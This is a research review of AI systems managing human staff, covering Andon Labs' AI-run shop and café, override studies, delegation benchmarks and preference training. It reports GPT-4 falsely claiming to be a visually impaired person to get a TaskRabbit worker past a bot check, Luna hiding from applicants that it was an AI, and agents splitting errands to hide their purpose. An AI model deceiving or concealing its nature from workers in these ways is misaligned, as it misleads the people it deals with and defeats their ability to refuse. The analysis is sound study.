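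*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than an algorithm's recommendations. To find out why, the researchers collected details from case reports that the algorithm didn't have, such as whether a defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. A model with these details predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges seem to have used the extra facts consistently, while the others probably reacted to something else. With so few judges this is only suggestive, but it suggests that people with local information also need to know which parts of it matter.

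Staff who screen calls about possible child abuse also seem to have some ability to tell when an algorithm is wrong. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* summarises research in which they were more likely to override an AI's recommendation when it was mistaken. Gupta (2020), in a summary of research on a child-welfare risk score, emphasises designs that let staff consider additional information before they accept or reject the score.

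Results are more ambiguous in Virginia, where judges received risk scores for felony sentencing. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges' discretion changed the tool's effect, and public safety didn't improve as the tool's designers had expected. A judge may reasonably depart from a score for reasons other than risk, such as keeping a sentence proportionate to the crime. Counting all such departures as errors would repeat the mistake of measuring losses only against the AI's own target. The paper also cites college admissions as a decision with no agreed right answer against which to score the person or the algorithm.

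### What checklists fix and leave open

If people sometimes depart from good practice through habit or haste, one response is to require the steps they are most likely to skip. A surgical safety checklist requires the team to pause at set moments to confirm things like the patient's identity and the site of the operation. It does not specify how the surgeon operates or, for the most part, what the team does if a check reveals a problem.

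In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths and complications fell after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. A later study of hospitals in Ontario, by David Urbach and colleagues, found no significant improvement. Both studies compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes in care could have affected either result. The hospitals may also have used their checklists differently, since a team can tick every box without having the discussion the checklist is meant to prompt.

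Confirming the patient's identity is a good candidate for a fixed step even if the average benefit is uncertain. A surgeon will rarely know anything that makes the check unnecessary. It takes seconds, and the mistake it prevents may be impossible to undo. The café's allergen checks have the same features.

Checklists can also do harm when they cover things that don't need fixing. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) studied a German bakery chain with 145 shops, where staff had to record details such as when bread came out of the oven and whether they had smiled at customers. The researchers asked workers and managers which checklists took the most time for the least benefit. The firm then removed two of them in a randomly chosen half of its shops.

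Sales rose by 2.7% in those shops. Food waste and theft didn't increase, and undercover shoppers gave the same scores as before. Fewer shop managers left, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because they had found the structure helpful. The extra sales don't seem to have come from the time saved, since sales rose about as much in quiet periods as in busy ones. Staff reported more trust and commitment, which suggests that the checklists had been reducing their goodwill toward the firm.

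Before the trial, the firm's regional managers predicted which of their shops would benefit. Sales rose by 5% in the shops they picked and not at all in the others. Data such as team size and staff experience didn't predict which shops would gain, so the regional managers evidently knew things about their shops that weren't in the records. An AI that manages many sites could ask people like them before deciding how tightly to instruct each site.

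Staff had found one of the two checklists demeaning, and the firm later abolished it everywhere. It brought back the other, which helped staff coordinate production. The trial changed how closely the firm monitored people rather than what they had authority to decide, so it doesn't test discretion directly. But it shows that a fixed procedure can have drawbacks even when nobody has a better way to do the task.

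### What an average leaves out

The average effect of overrides can be negative even when some of them are very valuable. Suppose the café's workers change the AI's number on 100 mornings and write down why. The figures below are made up.

| Reason the worker gave | Mornings | Average effect on profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a coach or large group arriving | 20 | +£30 | +£600 |
| The number felt too high | 50 | −£10 | −£500 |
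| Short of time | 30 | −£10 | −£300 |
| All overrides | 100 | −£2 | −£200 |

An AI that saw only the bottom row would ban overrides, saving £200 but giving up £600. If it also knew the reasons for the overrides, it could leave the first kind alone and deal with the others separately, for example by explaining the forecast to workers who think the number is too high and giving more notice to those who run out of time.

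Averages from a short period can also miss rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone looking at these prices would have known they were wrong. A company could run a field experiment for months without such an error, conclude that overrides lose money, and remove the people who would have caught one later.

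The results of some overrides are also hard to see. If the AI orders 40 sandwiches, the worker makes 60 and 58 sell, then 40 would have been too few. If the worker makes only 25 and they sell out, nobody knows how many more customers would have bought one. An AI that judges workers by waste alone will overrate those who make too few. Hoffman and colleagues had a similar problem with applicants whom nobody hired, which is why the ones hired later were so useful. The car-parts retailer avoided it by following the software in some shops and the merchants in others. An AI manager could do the same for choices where a mistake would do little harm, as long as the workers know about it.

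Logged reasons have weaknesses too. People write whatever is quickest, and if a wrong answer could lose them shifts, they'll choose the reason least likely to get them into trouble. If the café's AI banned changes for "the number felt too high", staff might soon invent coach parties to justify their changes. The AI can check some reasons against bookings or the till, but it will learn more if staff can admit "I just thought so" without penalty.

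The worker should give the reason when making the change, before anyone knows how lunch went, because people are good at explaining a result afterwards. A few words are enough. The bakery's experience is a reason not to ask for more. A form for every change would be another checklist, and workers might follow a number they know is wrong to avoid filling it in.

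## What AI managers of human staff have done in practice

Each algorithm in these field studies made one kind of decision, such as how many snacks to put in a vending machine. Since April 2026, Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, has let AI agents make nearly all of a manager's decisions, including whom to hire, at two small businesses. An agent named Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and one named Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm.

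### Two businesses with AI managers

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna, an AI manager that runs on Anthropic's Claude, to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and interviewed staff by phone. It watches the shop through security cameras.

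Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, had a similar brief. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Both agents therefore work under a goal rule. Their staff do the physical work and get instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging app.

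Andon Labs formally employs the staff, who have guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company opened the shop, it said nobody's living would, for now, depend only on an AI's decisions. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that human managers are supposed to intervene only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. In practice, they have also reminded Luna of its own attendance policy, reviewed a dismissal before carrying it out, and later made Luna check references before hiring.

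### When instructions are too tight

An AI that watches its staff through cameras, as Luna can, could easily write rules that are too strict, because a camera shows what a worker did but often not why. Suppose Luna saw someone standing idle and banned idling in the staff handbook. That person may have been waiting for a courier, but the ban would apply to everybody on every shift. Luna could avoid this mistake by asking the worker first. A busy human manager would miss most of what the cameras record, and so would leave staff some of the accidental freedom that Aghion and Tirole say workers get when their bosses are overloaded.

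An arrangement can also be too tight if it doesn't let staff act when the AI is unavailable. In June, two customers, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, and Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't accept cash or a card because, as The Next Web reports, nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A standing instruction such as "If I'm offline, sell at the marked price and send me a list later" would have allowed the employee to make the sale.

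### Mistakes that staff could see

In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode. Mona also noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling and ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Willison (2026) quotes these episodes from Andon Labs' own account.

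The baristas could stop the oven plan because Mona told them about it before anyone tried it, but they learned of the egg purchase too late to stop it. Local information helps only if the person who has it hears about a decision in time, and Mona handled purchasing alone. It could have sent the baristas a draft order and asked what they couldn't use.

Luna decided to leave the shop unstaffed for part of a busy weekend but changed its mind after discussing it with the team, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

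Mona also kept a task that someone at the café could have done much better. It applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back. A barista could have measured and drawn the pavement in a few minutes.

Bread is a closer decision. Landymore reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's repeated purchases on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When the record of an earlier order no longer fits, Mona can't take that order into account.

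The basic rule for delegation didn't account for an AI losing track of its orders, which adds to the errors caused by conditions it can't see. In the sandwich example where a fixed order had a slightly lower loss than letting the worker decide (50 against 52), memory lapses with an error variance of 30 would raise the order's loss to 80, so the worker should decide. The AI could instead keep a reliable list of its orders, which would remove this reason to delegate.

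### Leniency and forgetfulness

Over about four months, Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests and gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals. Seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice, and granting them left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog. Luna answered messages about lateness with "no worries" and offered to lend an employee money, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

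This made things easy for staff, but it isn't deliberate underspecification, because a manager who approves every request still requires people to ask and can start refusing at any time. Luna could have given staff a choice they could rely on by telling them, "Swap shifts however you like, as long as somebody opens the shop, and tell me by the evening before." Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either agent considered who should decide about leave. Mona may have approved requests simply because its instructions were to be easygoing.

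Luna left a more suitable decision to staff in one Slack message, which asked them to take a photo of the shop "whenever there's a natural moment". Employees can see when the customers have gone, which Luna may not be able to do, and a late photo does no harm. Mona has handled timing less considerately. It often messages the baristas at midnight to ask them to pick up supplies on their way to work, and the published accounts don't mention it telling them whether they may ignore the messages until their shift starts.

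Workers disagree about what an AI manager is like. One told Pirate Wires that working at Andon Market was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews reports that others found it "nauseating" and "disgusting" to report to an algorithm. An absent manager gives workers plenty of freedom but leaves them with nobody to settle a problem.

### The first dismissal

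In August 2026 Andon Labs dismissed an Andon Market employee on Luna's recommendation. The fullest account is TechFeed's Japanese summary of a report in The Decoder. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a handbook that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal for further ones. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of these late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee had also bought personal food on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

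Luna had lost track of the handbook and returned to it only when Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules. It first proposed a verbal warning. A researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal discussions, including written warnings. Luna then reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. LobsterBlog, drawing on a report in Time, describes the human prompt as a leading question from a manager who had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome.

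The Next Web also says that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months. This seems to contradict the other account, of 27 late arrivals and no warning, unless the two cover different periods.

Luna's silence could easily have misled the employee. The handbook fixed the starting time, but most late arrivals had no consequence, so the employee may have concluded that the rule no longer mattered. All 17 late arrivals later counted against the employee. Someone who has to answer for a choice needs to know that the choice is theirs, and nobody had told the employee this. An AI that finds it has stopped enforcing a rule should either announce that it has dropped the rule or give notice that it will enforce it from now on.

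### Other models on the same decisions

Andon Labs gave the same situation to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models tended to do so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. Andon Labs later tested the much older GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

With only three runs per model, a model that recommended dismissal every time might do so only about 30% of the time over many runs, and one that never recommended it might do so about 70% of the time. The pattern across models is therefore more informative than any single model's result.

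Andon Labs also replayed a hiring decision, and the models' choices differed less. Luna needed a replacement and had found an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent job changes.

| Stage of the hiring decision | Result in 21 replays |
|---|---|
| First recommendation | 21 in favour of hiring |
| After a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | 18 wanted to check references first |
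| After a paid trial shift, with no reference reached | 17 in favour of hiring |

Luna recommended hiring the applicant without having reached any references. Andon Labs, which had left the hiring method open, then required at least one reference, and the applicant didn't get the job. The reference check was the only step Andon Labs found it had to specify.

The models that were strict about dismissal were thus lenient about hiring, so a single scale from lenient to strict would describe them badly. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much freedom the models gave staff, because a model can dictate small details, such as how to fold the T-shirts, or let staff organise their own work, whether or not it is strict about dismissal.

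### How far two shops can be trusted as evidence

These are two shops with a handful of employees, and most of what is known about them comes from the company that runs them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. Reporters have more reason to write about mishaps such as exploding eggs than about a month of sensible rotas, so the published episodes probably make both agents look more erratic than they are. The staff also know they are in an experiment and that their pay is safe, which may make them more willing to laugh at a mistake or correct it.

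Basic facts differ between reports. Ynetnews reports that Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, while The Hustle says the shop is "down $62k", perhaps because someone confused the money left with the money lost. The Next Web says Luna's model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed says it is Claude Opus 4.8.

No one has run the same shop with a human manager, or with an AI that gave different instructions. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson blames the losses partly on Luna's leniency, but a gift shop can fail for many reasons. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop that by September had no customers and nothing useful to sell. The cases show that certain failures can happen and how they came about, but not how often AI managers fail in these ways or whether looser instructions would have earned more.

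Willison objects that the experiment takes up the time of people who never agreed to take part. They include the police and the suppliers to whom Mona sent several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct an order.

### Ride-hailing and warehouses

Before Luna and Mona existed, software already directed far more people, usually with much tighter instructions. In many Amazon warehouses, a scanner or screen shows workers which item to handle next, and the system records how fast they work and how long they pause. In 2019 the technology site The Verge published documents showing that Amazon had fired about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse within roughly a year for working too slowly. The system could generate warnings and dismissals automatically, although Amazon said supervisors could override it.

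The best recent evidence on the effects of this pace is a December 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee. The staff found that two of Amazon's internal studies had linked faster work to more injuries, and that the company had declined to adopt changes recommended in the studies. Amazon disputed the report and said one of the analyses was flawed. The studies concern speed, so they can't show whether workers would have had fewer injuries at the same speed if they had chosen the order of their tasks. But a job with high quotas and a fixed sequence of tasks is what Karasek called a high-strain job.

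Ride-hailing apps match drivers with passengers and set the fares, but most let drivers decide when to work. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) used the hours that Uber drivers chose to estimate what this freedom was worth to them. It concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from the job as they would have under less flexible schedules. The figure may not apply to workers in general, because people who want flexible hours are more likely to drive for Uber. One of the researchers also worked at Uber. The study still suggests that leaving one part of a directive open can matter a great deal to people, even when software decides most of the rest.

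A choice is less useful to workers who lack the facts they need to make it. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) describes Uber drivers who had about 15 seconds to accept a trip without seeing its destination or fare. They were formally free to refuse, but those who refused too many trips could lose access to the app. Uber has since begun showing many drivers the fare and destination in advance.

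### People hired for single errands

Platforms such as RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, let AI agents book people for physical errands. The person may see only a task, a place and a price. An agent can also split a job among several people so that each piece looks harmless and none of them knows what the whole job is for. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing work into small, checkable pieces, which can hide its purpose in the same way.

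When an agent explains the purpose of a task, workers can refuse it if they think it is wrong, or warn the agent if it has misunderstood something. If part of the purpose is private, the agent can say that it is leaving something out. For example, telling a courier "This is a birthday present, and I can't tell you who it's for" still gives them a fair idea of the errand.

The agent also has to tell the truth, or a worker's freedom to refuse is useless. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4, with some help from a researcher, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

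In a milder case of withholding information, Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it expected that telling them would "likely deter good applicants". Some of those applicants might have had good reasons to be deterred. A platform could reduce the problem by requiring a stated purpose and a responsible person's name for every errand, and by keeping a record of both.

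### The law

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers couriers, drivers and others who work through digital labour platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not use those systems to put undue pressure on them. The staff who oversee the systems need the authority to override them, and only a human may suspend a worker's account or end the contract. The directive also presumes that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, although the platform can contest this. A platform may therefore loosen its instructions to avoid an employer's obligations, even if this does not help workers make better decisions. Andon Café probably falls outside the directive because it employs baristas directly to serve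 customers in person, but EU data protection law still restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. In the United States, rejected applicants and dismissed workers can bring claims under existing employment law. *From Hire to Fire* describes Mobley v. Workday, in which a court let a man over 40 bring a nationwide collective action after screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. An employer can also be liable for what its AI arranges. When Luna approved a schedule with seven working days in a row, which may have breached California's labour law, Andon Labs bore the legal risk.

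## How to measure whether an AI leaves the right things open

Counting the choices an AI's instructions leave open is a poor way to measure its restraint, because vague instructions score well. "Do something about lunch" would be one of the highest-scoring directives a café worker could get, but it leaves out facts the worker needs, such as how many guests have booked and who has an allergy. A developer who trained a model to raise this count would teach it to give vague instructions.

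A better measure takes how often the model leaves a choice open when it should and subtracts how often it does so when it shouldn't. Suppose there are 100 cases of each kind. A model that leaves the choice open in 70 of the cases where it should and 60 where it shouldn't scores 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Another that leaves 70 and 15 open scores 0.55. Simply counting open choices would favour the first model, 130 to 85, even though that model barely distinguishes between the two kinds of case. A model that leaves everything open scores zero, and so does one that fixes everything. Medical statisticians use the same subtraction, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests, because a test that comes back positive for everyone catches every illness but doesn't separate the ill from the healthy.

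To use this score, researchers need cases of both kinds, with answers they can defend. Most existing tests have only one kind.

### Tests of support for human agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support a person's capacity to shape their own future: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. Sturgeon and colleagues connect encouraging learning to empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. On this behaviour, a reply loses seven points for giving away the answer and four for asking no guiding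 questions.

Of the behaviours tested, deferring important decisions to the user comes closest to leaving room for human judgment. In one test, a user with early-stage breast cancer has four days to choose between two operations, has had conflicting advice, and begs the AI to choose. Models earned 39% of the available points for deferring important decisions, ranging from 2% for GPT-4.1-mini to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

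Deferring is the right answer in all 500 of these tests, so a model that deferred on every decision, even trivial ones, could score very well. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers shouldn't treat the scores as targets.

They also tested nine newer models under different standing instructions. Deferral scores averaged 30 points higher under instructions to support the user's autonomy than under instructions to follow requests directly and efficiently. The gap was 51 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The autonomy instructions told models not to take control of important decisions, so part of the gap is simply models following instructions. A test result for an AI manager therefore applies to the model together with its instructions.

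*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, of up to six turns, between ten models and simulated users. It has 809 metrics. A model passes a positive metric by showing a desirable behaviour and a negative one by avoiding a harmful behaviour. The results for agency were well below the average.

| Area | Positive metrics passed | Negative metrics passed |
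|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Giving information in a way that preserves autonomy | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

A test that stops at an AI's first reply can wrongly record that the AI leaves decisions to people. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure job against an offer in another city. The model first gave a framework for comparing them and asked some questions. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." It later admitted that it had been too certain.

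The positive and negative metrics can't serve as the two rates in the subtraction, because they test different behaviours. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give two examples for agency, encouraging users to reflect and not making value judgments for them, and both reward leaving the decision to the user. The simulated users pushed the models towards failure, so the pass rates don't show how often these faults occur in ordinary use. A language model did the grading, and its grades matched those of the majority of human experts in 83% of the cases the experts reviewed. All ten models failed every time on seven negative metrics about intruding on people's planning, a result that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit before they attribute it to the models.

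Both benchmarks concern advice to users, who can ignore it more easily than a worker can ignore a manager.

### When an AI agent should ask first

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested models on cases where they should go ahead as well as cases where they should hold back. The AI in these cases works for a person rather than managing a worker, but the measurement problem is the same. Each of the 156 scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Asking for permission is separate from asking for a fact because an agent can know everything it needs and still lack the right to decide.

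Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and Pochampally counted how often each model acted when most of the students would have held back, and how often it held back when most would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite held back in 80% of the cases where most of the students would have, and in 29% of the cases where most would have acted, a difference of 0.51. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.26, mainly because it acted in 55% of the cases where most of the students would have held back.

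Agreement with the students is weak evidence of judgment on its own, because a bad method can also produce it. Pochampally wrote a rule that only checks for keywords. If the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information, the output is to ask for that information. If one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, the output is to ask for permission. Otherwise, it is to act. This rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, though it isn't a fair competitor because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios.

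The benchmark has 48 matched pairs of scenarios, meant to be identical except for one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, or who will see the result. In one pair, a user wants generated files cleaned up. In one version, the AI proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days; in the other, it proposes deleting the image permanently. The keyword rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, or 19%. The models' behaviour moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs. Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, but in all 12 pairs that varied how much harm a mistake would do, it acted equally often in both versions.

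A model can also react too strongly. When the user hadn't requested the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' rate fell by only 28 points, from 81% to 53%.

Good pairs are hard to write, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes shrank from 42 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's grew from 65 to 100. Posing the same decisions in five equivalent ways also changed how often GPT-OSS-20B acted by up to 52.5 points, though Opus 4.8's rate moved by only 4.2.

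Pochampally then had the models carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. They could ask the user a question instead of acting, but every model did so less often than when it judged a proposed action. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
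| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The two set-ups differed in several ways. For example, when the models acted, they had to work out the action themselves, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Nobody knows which difference caused the drop. The result is a reason not to rely on testing directives by showing a model two messages and asking it to pick the better one. A model that picks the looser message might still write tight ones when it runs a café.

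Three of the models also received written rules for when to ask, and followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy. An owner who knows that allergen checks must stay fixed can write that down and expect most models to comply. The harder cases to test are the choices no written rule covers.

### Models in the manager's role

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, built a simulated workplace where an AI manager runs projects, such as a marketing campaign or a contract negotiation, with a staff of AI agents and simulated humans. GPT-5 managed 20 projects in three ways. It either chose each step as the project went along, assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone, or carried out actions the simulator picked at random.

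| How GPT-5 managed | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints respected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Assigning everything at the start got more done, and Masters and colleagues suggest that a manager's interventions can sometimes do harm. This isn't clear evidence for discretion, because the two approaches differed in when the manager assigned tasks and how often it stepped in, and the tasks could have been equally detailed under both. The manager that stepped in more also respected more of the constraints, including deadlines and required approvals.

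The simulator scores goals, constraints, completion time, fit with the client's preferences and communication with the client, but not what the workers could decide. In a comparison of two models, GPT-5 split tasks into smaller ones 217 times and the older GPT-4.1 did so 15 times. Splitting tasks may have left workers with less to decide, but that wouldn't have lowered any score, and simulated workers don't get bored or quit.

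*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) takes the worker's experience into account. Across two experiments, 800 people played a manager who assigns each project to either an AI or a human worker, and 21 language models faced the same choices. The managers knew how accurate each worker would be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

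People gave up some accuracy for the worker's enjoyment. In the first experiment, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy, so a human who was 10 points less accurate than the AI had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work to make up for it. People gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant task than to giving them a pleasant one. In the second experiment, making up for one point of accuracy took 3.0 points of enjoyment at low stakes and 6.1 at high stakes.

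The stakes affected most models' choices more than people's. These models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low and less when they were high. At high stakes, five of the 21 models never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment.

Collins and colleagues measured who gets the task, not how much the worker may decide about it. Someone could enjoy a project even if every step is fixed. Researchers could adapt the method to discretion by telling a model how much the café would lose if the worker chose the number of sandwiches, and how much the worker wants to choose it, then varying both. The point at which the model switches from setting the number to leaving it open would show how large a loss it will accept to let the worker decide. That would test the reason for discretion that doesn't depend on the worker choosing better.

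### A proposed test for directives

None of these tests measures whether an AI's instructions leave the right choices open. The matched-pair test below is a proposal and has no results yet.

The model would run a simulated business and write to its workers in its own words, because models behave differently when they act than when they judge. Each scenario would have a second version that differs in one feature.

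| Feature | Leave the choice open | Fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the information | The worker can see the street, and the AI has only last month's sales | The AI has today's pre-orders, and the kitchen has no windows |
| Reversibility | The worker is writing the menu in chalk | The worker is about to have 2,000 menus printed |
| Need to coordinate | One worker prepares both the rolls and the fillings | Two workers prepare them at different sites and can't contact each other |
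| The worker's skill | The worker has run the lunch counter for two years | It is the worker's first morning |

Each pair needs to specify which choice the graders should look at. For most of these pairs, it is the number of sandwiches. For the menus, it is whether the worker may go ahead without showing anyone a draft. In both versions, the worker may be the best person to write the menu, but a spelling mistake in 2,000 printed copies is expensive to correct.

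Somebody also has to decide which answers are right. If only performance matters, the designers can set the quantities in the basic rule for delegation and calculate the answer. In the earlier example, the AI should leave the number to the worker if its own uncertainty is 100 and fix it if its uncertainty is 10. Close cases, such as an uncertainty of 50, would mostly add noise. For choices that people may have a right to make, the designers would need to ask both workers and managers and publish the disagreements. Pochampally's three students agreed unanimously on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, even though they had similar backgrounds.

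Each scenario would come with a list of facts the worker needs, such as the number of guests, so that a model couldn't score well by giving vague directives. A directive that leaves out any of these facts would count as an error in either version of the pair. The graders would also check whether the AI had limited the choice in another way, such as through the bread order.

With 100 pairs, the score from the start of this section equals the share of pairs in which the model switches the right way minus the share in which it switches the wrong way. A score of 0.10 can hide very different behaviour:

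| | Switches correctly | Switches the wrong way | Open in both versions | Fixed in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that mostly ignores the feature | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Model that reacts erratically | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Both models leave the choice open in 70 of the cases where they should and in 60 of the cases where they shouldn't. But the first model has a small, consistent tendency in the right direction, while the second model's result could easily be due to chance. Researchers should therefore publish all four counts.

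Pochampally's results suggest further precautions. Independent reviewers should check that only one feature changes in each pair. This will be hard when that feature is skill, since an experienced worker usually also has more local information. Some pairs should change only the wording, for example by calling an ordinary lunch "critical", and a good model's directive should be equally open in both versions. The designers should also write the best keyword rule they can and publish its score, because a rule that leaves the choice open whenever the brief contains "experienced" might beat several models.

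Even a well-made set of pairs would miss some faults. Pairs of single instructions can't show how much an AI decides for people in total, so some scenarios should last a whole shift. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't rule this out in their own test.

### Measures taken on people

A directive can leave the right things open and still fail to help the person receiving it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their benchmark. Passing a metric for supporting agency doesn't show that a model makes anyone more autonomous, and six-turn conversations can't show whether people lose skills. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign workers to different kinds of directive and measure the effects on them.

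One option is to repeat Shattuck and Woods's test of army officers with the comparison group it lacked. Before the shift, the café's owner writes down what they would want if the bread didn't arrive. Some workers get instructions to make a fixed number of sandwiches, and others get a goal with a statement of intent. Then the bread doesn't arrive, and the researchers count how many workers in each group do what the owner wanted. This test covers only surprises that the researchers think of in advance. A worker who acts on a better idea than the owner's would also score worse, unless separate judges rate the results without seeing the owner's answer.

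On ordinary mornings, researchers could check whether workers' departures from the AI's choice improve results. A goal rule gives the worker no number to depart from, so the AI would record its own number each morning without showing it to the worker. On some mornings, chosen at random, the worker would have to use that number. If the café does better on the mornings when the worker chooses, the AI was right to leave the choice open. Like the field studies of overrides, this comparison can miss lost sales and rare disasters. It also doesn't measure whether the worker wanted to make the decision.

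The usual job control questionnaire could help with that, if workers fill it in after several weeks. It measures how much control people feel they have, which can differ from how much they actually have, as it did in the maze experiment. So researchers should compare the answers with a record of what each worker could change.

Skill takes the longest to measure. Every month, workers could estimate demand for the same set of past mornings without seeing the AI's forecast. The set should include only mornings with sandwiches left over, because sales then show how many people wanted one. Everybody improves with practice, so the test should compare how fast workers improve when they choose the number of sandwiches with how fast they improve when they follow orders. If the least confident workers in one group quit, that group will seem to have learned more than it did. A forecasting test would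 miss other skills that discretion might teach, such as knowing what to tell customers when the food runs out.

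## How a model could be trained to leave decisions to people

Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They fit a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the first model so its answers score well. Someone who compares two instructions for a café worker can see that one has a number, a recipe and a deadline. They don't know that a coach will arrive at noon, so they can't tell that the other instruction would have let the worker feed 30 more people.

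### What preference training rewards

The best-known evidence that this training favours completeness is about length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer answers accounted for most of the improvement in reward during training. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the benefit of training on people's preferences.

People only slightly prefer longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed data in which the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that training can greatly amplify a slight skew like this.

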